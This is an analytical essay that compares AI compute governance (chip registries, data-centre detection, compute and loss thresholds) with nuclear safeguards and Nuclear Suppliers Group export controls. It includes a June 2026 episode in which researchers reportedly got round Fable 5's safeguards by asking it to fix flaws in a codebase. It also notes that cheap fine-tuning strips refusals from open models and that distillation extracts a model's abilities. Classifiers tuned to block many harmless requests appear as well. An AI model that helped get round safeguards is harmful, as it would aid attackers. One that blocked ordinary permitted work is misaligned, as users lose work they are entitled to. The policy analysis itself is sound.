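Chips are in some ways easier to account for than uranium. They are separate objects, so inspectors don't have to estimate how much of the stock is stuck in pipes, as they do with uranium. Manufacturers can give each chip a unique identity, and a registry could then track it from the factory to the scrapyard. Belfield thought that reports from only six companies would be enough to start a registry: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That list is already out of date because it omits SpaceX, which owns the largest AI data centre. But Nvidia could still report its sales to SpaceX, so a registry that covers the manufacturers would have recorded most of the growth.

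The registry could also exclude nearly all electronics. Sastry and colleagues estimate that about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was a high-end AI chip for data centres.

A chip count is harder to interpret than a quantity of uranium, because uranium of a given enrichment is the same everywhere, whereas chips differ in speed, memory and how fast they exchange data. Analysts often convert chips into "H100-equivalents" by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this method but cautions that operations per second are not a sufficient measure on their own.

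The answer also depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. ChinaTalk compares chips at eight bits. According to Shilov, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 960PR is twice as fast at four bits as people expected, an improvement that an eight-bit comparison could miss. Whoever runs a chip registry would have to keep revising the unit of measurement, whereas the IAEA can keep measuring nuclear material in kilograms.

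An inspector also needs to know how many missing chips would matter. No agency has set an equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity for chips, but we can work out a rough one. Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second and that a training run achieves 30 per cent of that speed. On those assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the 2023 US executive order, would take about 43,000 H100s three months.

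The three million H200s in the Council on Foreign Relations' scenario would be enough for about 70 such runs at once, as an H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100. If a registry failed to track 1.5 per cent of them, the missing chips could therefore be enough for a run at the threshold. Small percentage errors cause a similar problem in large nuclear plants. But to use the missing chips for such a run, someone would have to bring them together and link them, which would create a second chance to notice them.

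Chips also go out of date, whereas plutonium separated in the 1960s can still go into a bomb. Belfield points out that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile because new generations overtake them within years or even months. If suppliers cut a country off, it would soon fall behind, so refusing to sell chips is more effective than refusing to sell fissile material.

The same turnover makes record-keeping harder. Officials would have to register a new stock of chips every few years and check that owners had retired the old ones instead of reselling them. Hendrycks and colleagues list verifying that obsolete chips have been decommissioned among the "wicked" problems of compute security, which have no clear end point, but they treat updating a chip's built-in software to report its location as a well-defined technical task.

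### Finding chips that nobody declares

AI chips give off no radiation and can travel as ordinary electronic cargo. The lack of radiation makes less difference at a border than at a suspect site, because shielded highly enriched uranium can also get through border checks. At a suspect site, inspectors can find particles from uranium work even after the material has gone, but chips leave no similar trace.

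Trade records are a partial substitute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that combines customs and domestic production data to estimate where the world's AI chips are. Such a database can show that a small country is importing a surprising number of chips, but it cannot directly show chips that smugglers describe as other goods.

Chips become much easier to find when someone uses them in bulk. The largest data centres cover several football fields and need permits and heavy cooling and power equipment. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Cottier and Bye could see in satellite images that data centres had replaced villages at Horinger. Ansari adds that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat.

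These methods can find buildings, but on their own they can't establish what the computers inside are doing. Power use alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and Ansari notes that no published study measures how often a detector based on power use would raise a false alarm. A government could also put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Underground data centres exist, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer in one.

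How easily a training run can be detected depends on its size. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, an openly available language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. That is about 1/1,900 of Horinger's capacity for AI, and too little to spot from a satellite. The largest training runs, however, may soon need as much power as a city, while Kemp's small centrifuge plant could run on one diesel generator. A frontier data centre is therefore harder to hide than a centrifuge plant, even though individual chips are easier to hide than fissile material.

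### Closer to a centrifuge than to uranium

Sastry and colleagues note that their comparison of chips to uranium is imperfect, because uranium is the material being processed, while chips do the processing and data is their material. They therefore liken an individual chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

Whether chips are more like uranium or centrifuges affects which nuclear controls are relevant. The IAEA's accounting is built around material, which inspectors can weigh and follow from one plant to the next. States control centrifuges mainly by restricting exports of the machines and their parts, which works less well once a country can make its own. Because Iran makes its own, it may have hidden some. If chips resemble centrifuges, China's domestic production is a more serious problem than if they resembled uranium, because the nuclear regime has no reliable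 way to deal with a country that builds its own machines in secret.

The plan of Hendrycks and colleagues can survive this correction because it mainly aims to deny chips to groups that could never make them, just as export controls on centrifuges try to deny equipment. The correction does more damage to the hope that an "IAEA for AI" could learn who has dangerous models by counting chips. Inspectors who dismantle a centrifuge plant still have to find the uranium it has already enriched. Similarly, confiscating chips does nothing about a model already trained on them.

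Developers don't even need to own the chips. Sastry and colleagues note that users more commonly rent computing power from a cloud company, so a count of the chips in a country can miss what its developers can train. Nuclear power companies similarly pay foreign plants to enrich their uranium. But those plants have to ship the enriched uranium back in heavy cylinders, which officials can weigh and seal, while a developer can download a trained model.

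## Where the likeness breaks: copied models, better algorithms and general use

Chips are scarce and fairly easy to count, which helps them serve as a chokepoint. They do less well on three other criteria: whether a project fails without them, whether a given quantity will still indicate the same capability in 30 years, and whether an observer can tell dangerous use from ordinary use.

### Copies need no training chips

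The first developer of a frontier model needs AI chips, just as a bomb-maker needs fissile material, but anyone who obtains a copy of the finished model does not need the chips used to train it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

A thief who steals the IAEA's significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, has material for roughly one bomb and leaves a gap in the owner's accounts. If the thief instead copies a file of model weights, the original stays in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing, and the thief can make any number of further copies.

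Some developers also publish their weights on purpose. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) contrast this with helping another country's nuclear programme, which means moving reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across borders, where other governments can notice fairly easily. They write that very little can stop a model from spreading once a developer has released it openly. Users can also cheaply remove the model's built-in refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on chosen data.

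A rival can even imitate a model without seeing its weights. In distillation, people send a model a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has often accused foreign labs, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. The imitator still needs chips to train the copy, so distillation weakens the chokepoint less than theft does. Developers can also try to block distillation. Anthropic's Fable 5, launched in June 2026, sends an older model some of the requests that look like distillation, according to Hawley's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet*.

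In 2024 Klyman and Piliero wrote that anyone could download many models just one generation behind the cutting edge. The situation is similar in late 2026. The best open-weight models (those anyone can download) are Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by some months. Smaller open-weight models need very little hardware. In November Willison (2026) described running Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters, on a laptop.

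*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an essay by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in AI Frontiers, argues that states have much less reason to stockpile restricted chips if open models just behind the leaders are good enough for most businesses, criminals and core military tasks. A regime that monitors a few leading companies would then miss most of the uses that matter.

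Supporters of chip controls can reply that a copied model still needs chips to run. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding that trillion-parameter model takes 13 of them. Training a model at the 10²⁶ threshold takes about 43,000 H100s for three months. A criminal gang could plausibly rent or buy 13 H100s. But a company serving millions of customers, or a government that wants a large workforce of AI researchers, needs thousands of chips to run many copies at once.

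The reply has grown stronger as developers have changed how they use models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up around the time developers began spending more compute on running models and having them write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Someone who steals such a model needs more chips per answer to get its best results.

Chip controls can therefore still limit how much use a state or company makes of a copied model, but they do little to stop a small group that wants a model's help with a single attack. This is a problem for the plan proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, whose chip controls aim mainly at terrorists and small pariah states, because terrorists, at least, would need few chips. The plan therefore depends heavily on its other requirement, that developers keep the weights from being stolen.

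### How fast a compute limit goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so a limit written as a number of operations gradually lets through more capable models. Patel and Han (2026) measured part of this effect in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They paired older and newer model designs with older and newer public collections of training text, all from between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on these combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

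Over six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year.

The table applies that rate to a limit of 10²⁶ operations and shows how low the limit would have to go to keep stopping the same capability. It also gives the number of H100s that could reach the limit in three months, on the same assumptions as before. The last two columns assume that efficiency improves twice as fast, by a factor of 1.9 every six months.

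| Years after the start | Limit at 1.9 times a year | H100s | Limit at double speed | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 43,000 | 10²⁶ | 43,000 |
| 1 | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | 23,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 12,000 |
| 3 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 6,500 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| 5 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 1,800 | 1.8 × 10²³ | 80 |

At the slower rate, the limit after three years would be below the 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4. The IAEA's 25-kilogram figure has not changed since 1980.

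A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would bring in more organisations. Few companies can assemble 43,000 H100s, but many companies and some universities could assemble 1,800. The case for governing compute rested partly on having only five to ten developers to watch.

The yearly rate is a rough estimate. Patel and Han's models were tiny, with a ten-millionth of the compute that the limit allows. They suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have spare capacity. They also think that better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible at all, a benefit that an efficiency figure doesn't capture. Their experiment also doesn't cover anything developers do to a model after its initial training.

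The double-speed columns are an illustration, but there is some reason to take them seriously. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI progress twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to the research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic seems to have crossed it already. That threshold concerns overall progress in capability, so crossing it does not necessarily mean that efficiency is improving twice as fast.

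A cap on compute might itself slow algorithmic progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, suggests that many improved algorithms may emerge, or help, only at larger scales. If so, developers who could not train larger models would also find fewer efficiency improvements. Davidson is unsure, and notes that METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, foresaw no bottlenecks when it studied the pace of AI research.

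More fundamentally, Horowitz and Kahn question whether there is an amount worth setting. Even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, so it makes sense to ask how much uranium the first one takes. But AI becomes more useful gradually, as engines and electricity did. They allow that superintelligence could bring a similarly sudden change, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

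### What OpenAI's training data adds

Developers train a frontier model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In reinforcement learning, the developer then rewards it for good answers and successful work. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

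In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under ordinary scaling laws, each further reduction takes more compute than the last, so one would expect progress to slow unless spending rose steeply or methods improved.

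A compute limit would catch bigger training runs but miss better methods, so it matters which of them caused the break. METR's chart plots loss against release date, so it can't separate the two. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a fairly mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it put two years of research to use at once, then scaled up quickly with computing power it already had. On this account, a good part of the break comes from one company catching up, and some of it would have shown up as an increase in compute.

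According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers noted in December that two indexes of general capability do not show the same jump. They hypothesized that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. The figure of seven therefore can't serve as a rate of efficiency gain. It is still some evidence that progress can change pace within months, faster than most regulators revise a threshold.

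OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to use loss as a limit. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a scheme in which labs could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. Loss falls whether a lab uses more chips or better methods, so this would deal with much of the drift. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who prefers loss to compute alone because efficiency gains appear to account for so much of recent progress.

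Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, sees drawbacks to a loss limit, among them that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A lab that had reached its loss limit would have an incentive to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. It could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

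A loss limit would also be harder for outsiders to check. They can estimate compute from chips and electricity, but the lab measures loss by testing its own model, and OpenAI does this with private code. Nuclear inspectors don't face this trade-off, because the uranium they weigh is the material a bomb-maker needs.

### Civil and military use

Critics of the nuclear comparison also argue that AI has no clear line between civil and military use. Klyman and Piliero say nuclear technology has "hard lines" because a power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium. The United States has based energy agreements with nearly 50 countries on this distinction. Its partners receive fuel for light-water reactors, the most common kind, and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. A supplier could not sell a peaceful-only version of an AI system in the same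 way. Klyman and Piliero point out that a model used to help chemists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that weapons are a smaller part of AI's use than of nuclear technology's. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the bomb is the most important political fact about nuclear fission. They expect AI's most common uses to be commercial, or military but not weapons, such as software that helps officers make decisions. Afina and Lewis call AI "the very opposite of nuclear weapons" because developers increasingly design it for mass use. Strict controls on AI would therefore burden ordinary users far more than strict controls on uranium enrichment do, and more companies and voters would oppose them.

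The critics overstate how tidy the nuclear side is. Klyman and Piliero describe reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose, yet commercial plants do it to recover fuel. Enrichment has no clear line between peaceful and military use either, as the dispute over the 20 per cent limit shows. Röhrlich argues that such thresholds come from political, legal and technical negotiation, not from the technology alone. States adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most foolproof.

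Röhrlich is right that nature did not supply the nuclear line, but negotiators may still be unable to draw one for AI. In negotiations over uranium, they could use enrichment, a number that inspectors can measure and that rises as material gets closer to a bomb. AI has no equivalent measure. The compute needed for a given ability changes as algorithms improve, loss leaves out half of the training, and tests of dangerous abilities often detect skills that defenders need as much as attackers do. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them.

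### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic tried to set its own limits on the use of a model in June 2026, and the US government intervened within three days. On 9 June the company released one model as two products. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block requests that might help an attacker. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a margin of safety. Because both products used the same model, the limits depended on the customer and the request.

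On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to provide either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the letter's arrival time as 5.21 p.m. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

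The order followed a day of hurried calls, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). Anthropic complained that the letter lacked specifics. It understood that the way around the safeguards was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

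Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter works as a catch-all control, a rule that requires a licence for an unlisted item when someone may intend it for a forbidden use. He cited a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries and a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

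Lawyers doubted that these powers extended that far. The *Harvard Law Review* essay points out that the regulation applies to a defined set of countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country. US rules treat the release of technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable sends a question and receives an answer, without seeing the weights or the source code. The department had said in 2016 that potential access does not count as a release, and it had classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

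Commerce could answer that distillation turns access to a model into a kind of release. Harvard Law Review finds that the rules for ordinary software offer little support for that argument. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules don't count it as an export to give that version to a foreigner in the United States. Commerce also had no classification for model weights to rely on, because the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have created one.

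Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the extension of export controls to models and access to them unprecedented. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise stressed that Lutnick had applied laws on transferring technology to merely using it.

In a letter dated 18 June, House members asked Lutnick about what they called a "significant new application" of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

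The House had already passed a related bill in January to let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes it as an attempt to close what some people see as a gap in the law.

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again. It withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after the letter. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the basis for the withdrawal as an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding.

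The order quickly took two leading models out of use worldwide with a single letter, and nobody had to count chips or find data centres. Nuclear exporters have no comparable power over uranium that a buyer already holds. The order worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled and chose to obey at once. The government could not have withdrawn a model whose weights were already on other people's machines.

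It is less clear that the order kept anything dangerous from foreign users. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reports that all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and Rasser warns against assuming its claims are correct. If they are, foreign users could have got the same help from Kimi's Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, which Commerce has no power to license. Moonshot has also published the weights of earlier Kimi K2 models, and no government can recall them.

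Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that would review the security of frontier models and have remedies short of a shutdown. Washington has also tried acting earlier. According to DW, it asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A restriction at that stage affects fewer users and is easier to enforce, provided the developer keeps the weights secure.

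## Export lists: how the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls equipment and technology

AI chips resemble centrifuges more than uranium, so the export lists that restrict centrifuges are probably the layer of nuclear controls closest to what a government could do with chips. The most important lists belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose 48 member governments follow two sets of guidelines. Part 1 covers goods made for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and Part 2 covers dual-use items. Members wrote most of the rules after buyers got around earlier ones.

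### India's test and the trigger list

The oldest rule is Article III.2 of the NPT, which bars members from supplying a non-nuclear-weapon state with fissile material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or using it, unless the material comes under IAEA safeguards. A non-nuclear-weapon state is any country except the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear-armed. The treaty does not define the quoted phrase, so fifteen exporting states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on what it meant. Their list became known as the trigger list because exporting an item on it triggers safeguards, according to a history in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

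In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied. CIRUS had no safeguards, partly because the two governments had agreed the transfer before the IAEA existed, as Stewart (2025) explains in *Finally a functional regime*, a history based on British and American archives. The only control on the reactor was India's promise of peaceful use. India maintained that it had kept this promise, since it called the explosion peaceful.

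Zangger's list could not close this gap, because France, a major exporter, had not joined the NPT and objected to rules based on it. The United States therefore invited France and five other suppliers, including the Soviet Union, to talks in London in 1975. The United States, Britain and Canada wanted buyers to accept "full-scope" safeguards, meaning inspection of all their nuclear activities, but France refused. The guidelines that the group published in 1978 did not require full-scope safeguards, so a country could import one inspected reactor and build an uninspected one beside it. The group held no full meeting between September 1977 and March 1991. It made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply in 1992, the year France joined the NPT.

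Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), a supplier should approve a trigger-list export to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if that state has put all the nuclear material in its present and future peaceful activities under IAEA safeguards. The buyer's government should also formally rule out any use in a nuclear explosive and guard the goods against theft. The rules exempt small quantities, such as exports of less than 500 kilograms of natural uranium to one country in a year.

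A buyer that wants to pass the goods on has to get the same assurances from the next recipient. It also needs the original supplier's consent to pass on enrichment or reprocessing equipment, or material usable in weapons. The consent rule also covers equipment of the same type that the buyer has derived from its imports, so the buyer can't avoid the rule by exporting copies.

The group sets extra conditions on exports of enrichment and reprocessing plants because these plants make bomb material directly. A buying country should be an NPT member in full compliance and have effective export controls of its own. It should also have accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access, or be applying suitable safeguards in the meantime. Those safeguards can include a regional accounting system, such as the one that Argentina and Brazil, both members of the group, run together.

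A supplier of an enrichment plant should seek a binding promise that the buyer will not enrich uranium above 20 per cent. It should also avoid sharing how the machines are designed and made, so that the buyer can run the plant but not copy it. Suppliers should encourage buyers to accept multinational plants instead of national ones, a much weaker version of what Barnard and colleagues proposed in 1946.

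A supplier can still refuse a buyer that meets every condition. Since 1994, members have agreed to approve a trigger-list export only when they are satisfied that it would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Pakistan, Iraq and the "grey area"

Under the trigger list, a state that can't buy a centrifuge plant can still buy ordinary industrial goods and build the plant itself. British officials called such goods "grey area" items, and one official said they had "respectable uses, usually outside the nuclear field".

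Pakistan's nuclear programme depended on equipment that also had civilian uses. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, had obtained centrifuge designs from URENCO, a European enrichment company, and went back to Pakistan in 1975. His buyers then approached URENCO's suppliers for equipment including inverters, also called frequency changers, which set the speed of electric motors. Lifts and many other machines use inverters, but only a few models reach the frequencies that a centrifuge needs.

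By 1976, British officials had spotted orders that showed Pakistan was trying to enrich uranium with centrifuges. In October 1978, an official at the Department of Trade reluctantly accepted export controls on inverters, but still doubted that they would work and worried about their effect on other trade. The NSG was not meeting, so Britain approached the other countries that made inverters one at a time. Stewart dates Pakistan's first working centrifuges to 1978.

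Stewart thinks the NSG would probably have coordinated controls on dual-use goods if it had kept meeting. That is plausible, but the Trade official's worries suggest members would also have argued about the cost to their exporters.

Iraq gave suppliers a reason to stop arguing about the full-scope safeguards condition, which they had disputed since 1975. Iraq already met that condition, since it belonged to the NPT and had accepted IAEA safeguards on all its declared material, but inspectors found a large secret weapons programme there after the 1991 Gulf War. The group's own history, which the IAEA reissued as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), says that "one state party" to the NPT had bought dual-use items that the guidelines did not cover and used them to build trigger-list items.

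Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group on dual-use controls, later denied that Iraq had revealed a new problem, but he gave the war much of the credit for the political support that produced an early agreement. The group's negotiators met four times in nine months and finished by early 1992. The first dual-use list had some 65 items and took effect on 1 January 1993, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. The list came about seventeen years after the first British warning.

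### How the dual-use list describes a machine

A trigger-list entry depends mainly on whether someone designed or prepared the item for nuclear use. That test doesn't work for general-purpose equipment such as a lathe, so the dual-use list relies mostly on measurable features that a manufacturer can compare with a data sheet. These examples come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), and the last column gives one reason a weapons programme would want each item.

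| Item | Main features that put it on the list | Use in a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency changer | Multiphase output of at least 40 volt-amperes, at 600 hertz or more, with frequency control better than 0.2% | Driving centrifuge motors |
| Lathe | Positions its tool to within less than 6 micrometres and can machine diameters above 35 millimetres | Shaping bomb or centrifuge parts |
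| Pressure gauge | Sensor and seals of aluminium, nickel or another resistant material, with an error below 1% on a scale of under 13 kilopascals | Measuring corrosive uranium gas |
| Induction furnace | Works above 850°C in a vacuum or inert gas, with a coil no wider than 600 millimetres and at least 5 kilowatts of power | Melting and casting uranium or plutonium |

An item is generally controlled only if it meets every condition in its entry. Mains electricity alternates at 50 or 60 hertz, so the 600-hertz minimum alone excludes most frequency changers. Members have also made exceptions for particular industries, including machine tools that can make only gears or crankshafts and induction furnaces for semiconductor wafers.

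Some control thresholds are far below what a bomb would require. The list covers electromagnetic isotope separators, which use magnets to sort atoms by weight, if their beam current is 50 milliamperes or more. According to a technical note, one ion source of that size cannot produce more than 3 grams of highly enriched uranium a year. At that rate, it would take more than 8,000 sources running for a year to produce the IAEA's significant quantity. Members have evidently preferred to keep a margin of safety, even though it means small laboratories must apply for licences.

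Under Part 2, members should not approve a listed export for use in a nuclear explosive, or in uninspected nuclear fuel work, in a non-nuclear-weapon state. They should also refuse when there is an "unacceptable risk of diversion" to such uses or to nuclear terrorism. VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025) describes these as criteria for judging risk, in contrast to the conditions of supply in Part 1. A supplier that trusts the buyer can therefore sell a precision lathe to a country without full-scope safeguards, even though Part 1 generally bars it from selling that country a reactor.

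A buyer can also avoid the list by choosing a machine whose specifications fall just short of it. In 2004, members responded with a catch-all control on anything that is, or may be, intended for use in connection with a nuclear explosive. Read literally, the catch-all is narrower than the general rule because it doesn't mention uninspected enrichment. Applying it also requires someone to suspect the buyer. Officials can check a lathe's specifications against a list, but they have to learn the buyer's intentions from intelligence or a wary salesperson.

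### A frequency changer goes through licensing

Suppose a British company receives an order for 300 frequency changers from a trading firm in an NPT country that does not follow the NSG guidelines. The firm says a furniture factory will use them to run cutting tools. Each unit delivers 2,000 volt-amperes at up to 1,000 hertz and controls the frequency to within 0.1 per cent.

The company begins with the national control list because the NSG's lists have no legal force. In the UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025), the letter N marks entries from the NSG dual-use list and T marks entries from the trigger list. The units exceed all three limits, so the company needs a licence. If the company had designed them especially for centrifuges, they would be on the trigger list, and the sale would require full-scope safeguards.

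A seller could not avoid the controls by limiting the units to 590 hertz and sending the buyer a program that removes the limit, because software specially designed for that purpose is also on the list. Hiding the units inside a bigger machine would not necessarily work either, because they still count if they are its principal element and the buyer could feasibly remove them.

The company applies to the Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU). (ECJU's *Export of nuclear equipment material and technology trigger list requirements* says it assesses applications for trigger-list goods together with nonproliferation officials in the energy department.) Before approving the sale, officials should obtain a signed statement of what the units are for and where the buyer will use them, and an assurance that neither the units nor copies of them will go into a nuclear explosive or an uninspected nuclear plant.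 Because the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines, Britain should also secure a promise that nobody will re-export the units without its consent.

Officials then judge whether the story is believable. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines, they should consider the country's treaty commitments, its own export controls and any record of illicit buying. They should also consider whether the goods suit the stated use, and whether that use suits the buyer. In this example, the factory's tools run at 300 hertz, so it has no need for 1,000. Another member recently refused to let the same trading firm buy vacuum pumps. These facts don't prove that anyone is building centrifuges, but officials don't need proof to find the risk unacceptable, and they refuse the licence.

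Britain then notifies the other members through an information system that the United States runs. If the trading firm tries a Swiss manufacturer next, Switzerland should consult Britain before approving the sale. Switzerland can still approve it even if Britain objects, since the group takes no collective decisions on licences. Members are only "encouraged" to share refusals made under the catch-all, though these may concern the buyers who have studied the list most carefully.

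A refusal can also affect later sales of more sensitive goods. Suppliers should be especially cautious about exporting enrichment or reprocessing technology to a country if more than one member has an active refusal notice against organisations there.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group says its members have refused listed items to few NPT countries, and that almost all refusals have involved states with uninspected nuclear programmes. That fits a system meant to let most trade through. It also means that an NPT member with a secret programme, as Iraq once was, may meet little resistance when buying listed items until somebody becomes suspicious.

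### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

The dual-use list depends on sellers working in countries with export controls. That condition failed when Khan and his associates, who had earlier bought for Pakistan, began selling centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

In October 2003, American and British intelligence had the *BBC China*, a ship bound for Libya, diverted to Italy. It carried thousands of centrifuge parts that a Malaysian company had made and sent through Dubai. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the NSG. The factory could make components from drawings without producing a complete centrifuge, and traders could change the paperwork in Dubai's busy port. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

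This time, a private supply chain evaded the controls. It ran largely outside NSG member countries, but it also had people and workshops in Switzerland, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, all of which had joined the group. The network therefore exposed weak enforcement inside the group as well as missing laws outside it.

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which binds all states. It requires them to adopt and enforce laws against helping private groups acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related exports, including goods that only pass through their ports. Earlier rules had applied to states that chose to join a treaty or a suppliers' group. The resolution applied to Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates without either having to join anything.

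The resolution has no control list and leaves governments considerable room to decide which controls are "appropriate". The NSG presents its guidelines as a ready-made way to comply. Members also used the resolution to strengthen their own rules. They now consider a buyer's failure to control exports and transshipment when licensing dual-use exports, and treat it as a reason for restraint in trigger-list sales if it creates a risk of unauthorised re-export. The group adopted its catch-all control in the same year as the resolution.

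### Consensus and national enforcement

Any change to the guidelines needs the agreement of every member, so one country can hold up a change, as France did by objecting to full-scope safeguards. After 1992, members agreed that they should restrain exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology, but they spent much of the next two decades discussing more detailed rules.

Technical updates are easier. Between 2010 and 2013, members reviewed both lists and agreed on 54 amendments. At their 2025 meeting, they revised the entry for turboexpanders, machines used to make heavy water, to match their actual operating temperatures, according to a presentation by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026).

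Agreement in the group does not change any country's law, because the guidelines are not legally binding. Nearly every instruction in them uses the word "should". Each government can adopt changes when the group announces them each year or wait for the IAEA to publish them, which happens every three years. A company may therefore need a licence to export something that a competitor in a neighbouring country can still export without one.

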